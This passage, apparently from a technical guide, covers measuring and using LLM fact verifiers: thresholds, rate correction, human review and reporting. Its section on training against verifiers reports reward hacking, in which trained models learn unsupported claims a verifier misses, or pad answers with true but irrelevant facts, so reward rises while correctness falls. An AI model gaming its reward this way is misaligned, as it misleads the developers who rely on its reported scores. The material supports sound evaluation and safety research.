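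A verifier setting with higher balanced accuracy can give a worse estimate of the share of claims that are unsupported. Suppose the true share is 5%. At a lenient threshold, the verifier has a TPR of 97% and a TNR of 50%, for a balanced accuracy of 73.5%. It flags 5.4% of claims, which is close to the true 5% because misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. At a strict threshold, it has a TPR of 85% and a TNR of 80%, which raises balanced accuracy to 82.5%. But it now flags 18.3% of claims, and most of those are false alarms.

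The lenient threshold is still a poor choice for filtering answers, because it lets half of the unsupported claims through. Out of every 100 claims, the strict threshold catches 1.5 more unsupported ones and raises 11.4 more false alarms. It is therefore the better filter if missing an error is more than about eight times as harmful as a false alarm. A team that uses one verifier both to filter answers and to report error rates may need two thresholds.

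### Correcting an estimated rate

If a verifier gives only verdicts, there is no threshold to adjust. The alternative is to correct the flagged share $f$ for the verifier's known error rates. The real share of unsupported claims is

$$q = \frac{f - (1 - TPR)}{TPR + TNR - 1}$$

Suppose the verifier flags 20% of claims and has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%. False alarms would make up at most 10 percentage points of that 20%, and the formula gives $(0.20 - 0.10)/0.60$, or 16.7%. If the TPR is really 85%, the result falls to $(0.20 - 0.15)/0.55$, or 9.1%, and at a TPR of 80% it is zero.

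The TNR matters much less here. Changing it from 70% to 60% or 80% moves the estimate only to 20% or 14.3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between supported and unsupported claims, which in this case assigns about 70% of them to supported claims. With 460 labels, that division gives a margin of about 5 points on the corrected estimate, compared with about 7 points for the 320 unsupported and 140 supported claims from the calculation above.

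Both margins are wider than the margin of about 3.4 points that would come from having people label 460 claims drawn at random from the same material and counting the unsupported ones. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is more precise than this direct count, given the same number of human labels and unlimited verdicts from the verifier. For a verifier with equal TPR and TNR, balanced accuracy must be above 85% when half of the claims are unsupported, and above about 93% when a tenth are. The leading systems on LLM-AggreFact score about 80%.

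A verifier can still make a random sample of human labels go further. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends a method called PPI++, which starts from the human count and adjusts it:

$$\hat{q} = h + \lambda\,(f_{\text{all}} - f_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $h$ is the share of labelled claims that people found unsupported, $f_{\text{all}}$ is the share of all claims that the verifier flags, and $f_{\text{labelled}}$ is the share it flags in the labelled sample. Suppose people find 15% of their sample unsupported, and the verifier flags 18% of that sample but 20% of all claims. The sample probably has a slightly smaller share of unsupported claims than the full set, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the estimate rises to 16%. The method sets $\lambda$ to reduce the estimate's uncertainty. For a useless verifier, $\lambda$ is near zero and the estimate stays close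 to $h$. For the verifier with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, the reduction in uncertainty would be equivalent to having about 45% more labels.

The main reason to prefer the older correction is that PPI++ needs new labels for each system. Lee and colleagues show that the older formula stays accurate when the mix of supported and unsupported claims changes, as long as the verifier's TPR and TNR stay the same, so a team could label one set of claims and reuse the error rates for every new model.

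In practice, the error rates often change. Fiedler tested two judges that marked answers to exam questions as correct or incorrect, a task close to fact verification. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of +14.9 points was too high.

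When Mistral Large was the judge, $TPR + TNR - 1$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, a warning sign because 0.09 is barely better than guessing. Fiedler recommends checking this figure for each model before trusting any correction. But a correction can still mislead when this check shows no problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's error rates looked similar for both, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

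Godbole and Jia's trials with a fact verifier lead to the same conclusion. The correction reduced the average error in only 12 of the 24 trials. On CNN/DM, the average error after correction was 1.8 to 2.4 points with labelled sentences from any of the four weaker models, but 18.2 points with sentences from GPT-4 and 65.6 with sentences from GPT-3.5. Only 0.8% of GPT-3.5's sentences were unsupported, so a sample of 500 would contain about four from which to estimate the TNR. Godbole and Jia advise against using the most reliable system for calibration. On the recent news summaries, however, the correction made the estimates worse whichever system's sentences were used.

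### When to ask a person or a stronger model

A second opinion is worth using only where it is more accurate than the first. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their verifier searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid judgements that agreed with the majority.

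| Who judges | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| People for the 280, verifier for the rest | 89.3% | 71.3% |

Sending every sentence to people for review would have lowered accuracy by seven points. Sending only the 280 on which the verifier's confidence was 62% or less raised it by 1.6 points, a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts, or one for every nine sentences sent. If having several people review a sentence cost $5, each additional correct verdict would cost about $46. The real gain may be slightly smaller, because Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure it.

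Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they see. It reached 91.3% when they received the verifier's search results and selected quotations. When they also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied too much on the verifier, which was often wrong on these sentences. The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as the reviewers gained practice, so a team should repeat the comparison from time to time.

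A stronger or more thorough verifier can replace a person. DeepFact-Eval, the search agent built by Huang and colleagues, can check claims one at a time or in groups of related claims that share searches. The TNR column is calculated from the published precision and TPR.

| Version (GPT-4.1) | Cost per claim | Accuracy | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim at a time | $1.16 | 83.4% | 88.2% | about 76% |
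| Groups of five | $0.30 | 77.9% | 88.2% | about 62% |
| Groups of ten | $0.21 | 76.3% | 89.0% | about 57% |

Checking a report with 200 claims costs $232, $60 or $42, depending on the version. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality from grouping as minor, and the drop in overall accuracy is modest, but accuracy falls only on the unsupported claims. The $42 version misses about 43% of them, compared with 24% for the $232 version.

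Checking claims one at a time instead of in groups of ten costs $0.95 more per claim and gets 7.1 more verdicts right out of every 100, or about $13 for each additional correct verdict. That is cheap for a medical guideline but expensive for a blog post. A mixed system would check every claim in groups, then recheck some individually. Rechecking 30% of them would bring the average cost to about $0.56 per claim. Whether this achieves most of the accuracy gain depends on how well the verifier's confidence in its grouped verdicts predicts its mistakes, which users can measure on a local test set.

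A person should check claims such as drug doses and accusations against named individuals, however confident the verifier is. It is also worth having a person check a small random sample of the other confident verdicts, because otherwise nobody will notice if the verifier starts making confident mistakes on a new subject.

### Training a model against a verifier

When developers use a verifier's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, an unsupported claim that the verifier accepts gets the same reward as a supported one, so training does not discourage it. If such claims are also easier to write, they will become more common.

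Suppose 20% of a model's claims are unsupported and the verifier catches three-quarters of them. Ignoring false alarms, it flags 15% of all claims. After training, 22% of the model's claims might be unsupported, but nearly all of them are of a kind the verifier misses, so it flags only 2% of all claims. The training report would show a large improvement although the model had become slightly worse. The verifier itself would be unchanged, but its TNR would have fallen from 75% to 9% because the model's claims had changed.

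Several papers from the autumn of 2026 analyse this effect. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses a mathematical model of training to identify conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls. *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of the research, concludes that a verifier's errors become part of the trained model's behaviour. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* trained a four-billion-parameter model with deliberately degraded verifiers on a task that a program can check exactly, and used that program to score every output. With one of these verifiers, the model's true score ended lower in every repeat of the experiment than that of a model trained on exact rewards.

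Open-ended text has no exact checker, so Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three stronger models in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, with rewards from a verifier that checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they counted the criteria that the verifier had newly accepted as met but all three panel members rejected.

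| Verifier used in training | Medical: wrongly accepted | Science: wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the training verifier, agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria. The rewards it gave kept rising to the end of training, but the trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. This decline is probably real, because HealthBench is independent of both the training verifier and the panel, which can also be wrong.

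The errors resemble those of fact verifiers. In 36% of the wrongly accepted cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the verifier read something into the answer, and in 29% it matched the topic or a related idea instead of the exact point. These shares hardly changed during training or between the two verifiers, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors. A developer who has sorted a verifier's errors by cause may therefore be able to predict which ones a trained model will exploit.

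A reward based on a verifier can also fail even when every verdict is right. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward based on VeriScore. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The table shows how different rewards affected the share of supported claims and how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

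| Reward | Supported claims | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Share of claims supported | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus the number of supported claims | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Share of claims supported, plus relevance and quality | 68.1% | 54.4% |

The reward with the best factuality score produced the least useful answers. Adding a comparison with the original model's answer solved most of this problem and lowered the factuality score by less than two points compared with rewarding support alone. No person checked the results. The final evaluation used different models from those in training but the same VeriScore method, so errors that this method tends to miss could have gone undetected.

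Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried a simpler reward. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise, so padding an answer with true statements doesn't raise it. Training with this reward cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate in long answers by 39.3% and lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general usefulness, by 1.4%. With a graded VeriScore reward, that score fell by 22.8%. The graded reward seems to have had no relevance term, so the comparison doesn't show that an all-or-nothing reward is better than the combined one in the table above.

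The all-or-nothing reward penalises only contradictions, so a claim that the documents never mention passes. A model could in principle learn to write about things the documents do not cover. Chen, Asai and colleagues guarded against this by using an evaluation that required support for each claim. They found that the trained model made far fewer false claims and almost as many correct ones.

Anyone who trains a model against a verifier should use a different verifier for evaluation and have people label new claims throughout training. The claims that the training verifier accepts are the most useful to label. Labelling 200 of them at each checkpoint is enough to measure a 10% error rate among them to within about 4 percentage points. Training should stop if that error rate rises while the reward is also rising.

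### What an evaluation should report

Godbole and Jia and Fiedler both give advice on reporting. Combined with the lessons of the label audits, it suggests that an evaluation of a verifier should include:

- the model version, prompt and threshold, and whether the verifier received whole documents, chunks or search results;
- the written standard for "supported", who applied it, how often they agreed, and how many claims they left as ambiguous;
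- TPR and TNR for each dataset and each system that wrote the claims, with the number of claims behind each rate and a confidence interval;
- for each system, the share of claims that the verifier flagged next to the share that people found unsupported, and the method and labels behind any correction;
- the version of the benchmark, and how many agreements as well as disagreements with its labels people have reread;
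- the cost per claim, and the share of claims that went to a person or a stronger model;
- for a verifier used in training, its error rates on claims written by the trained model.
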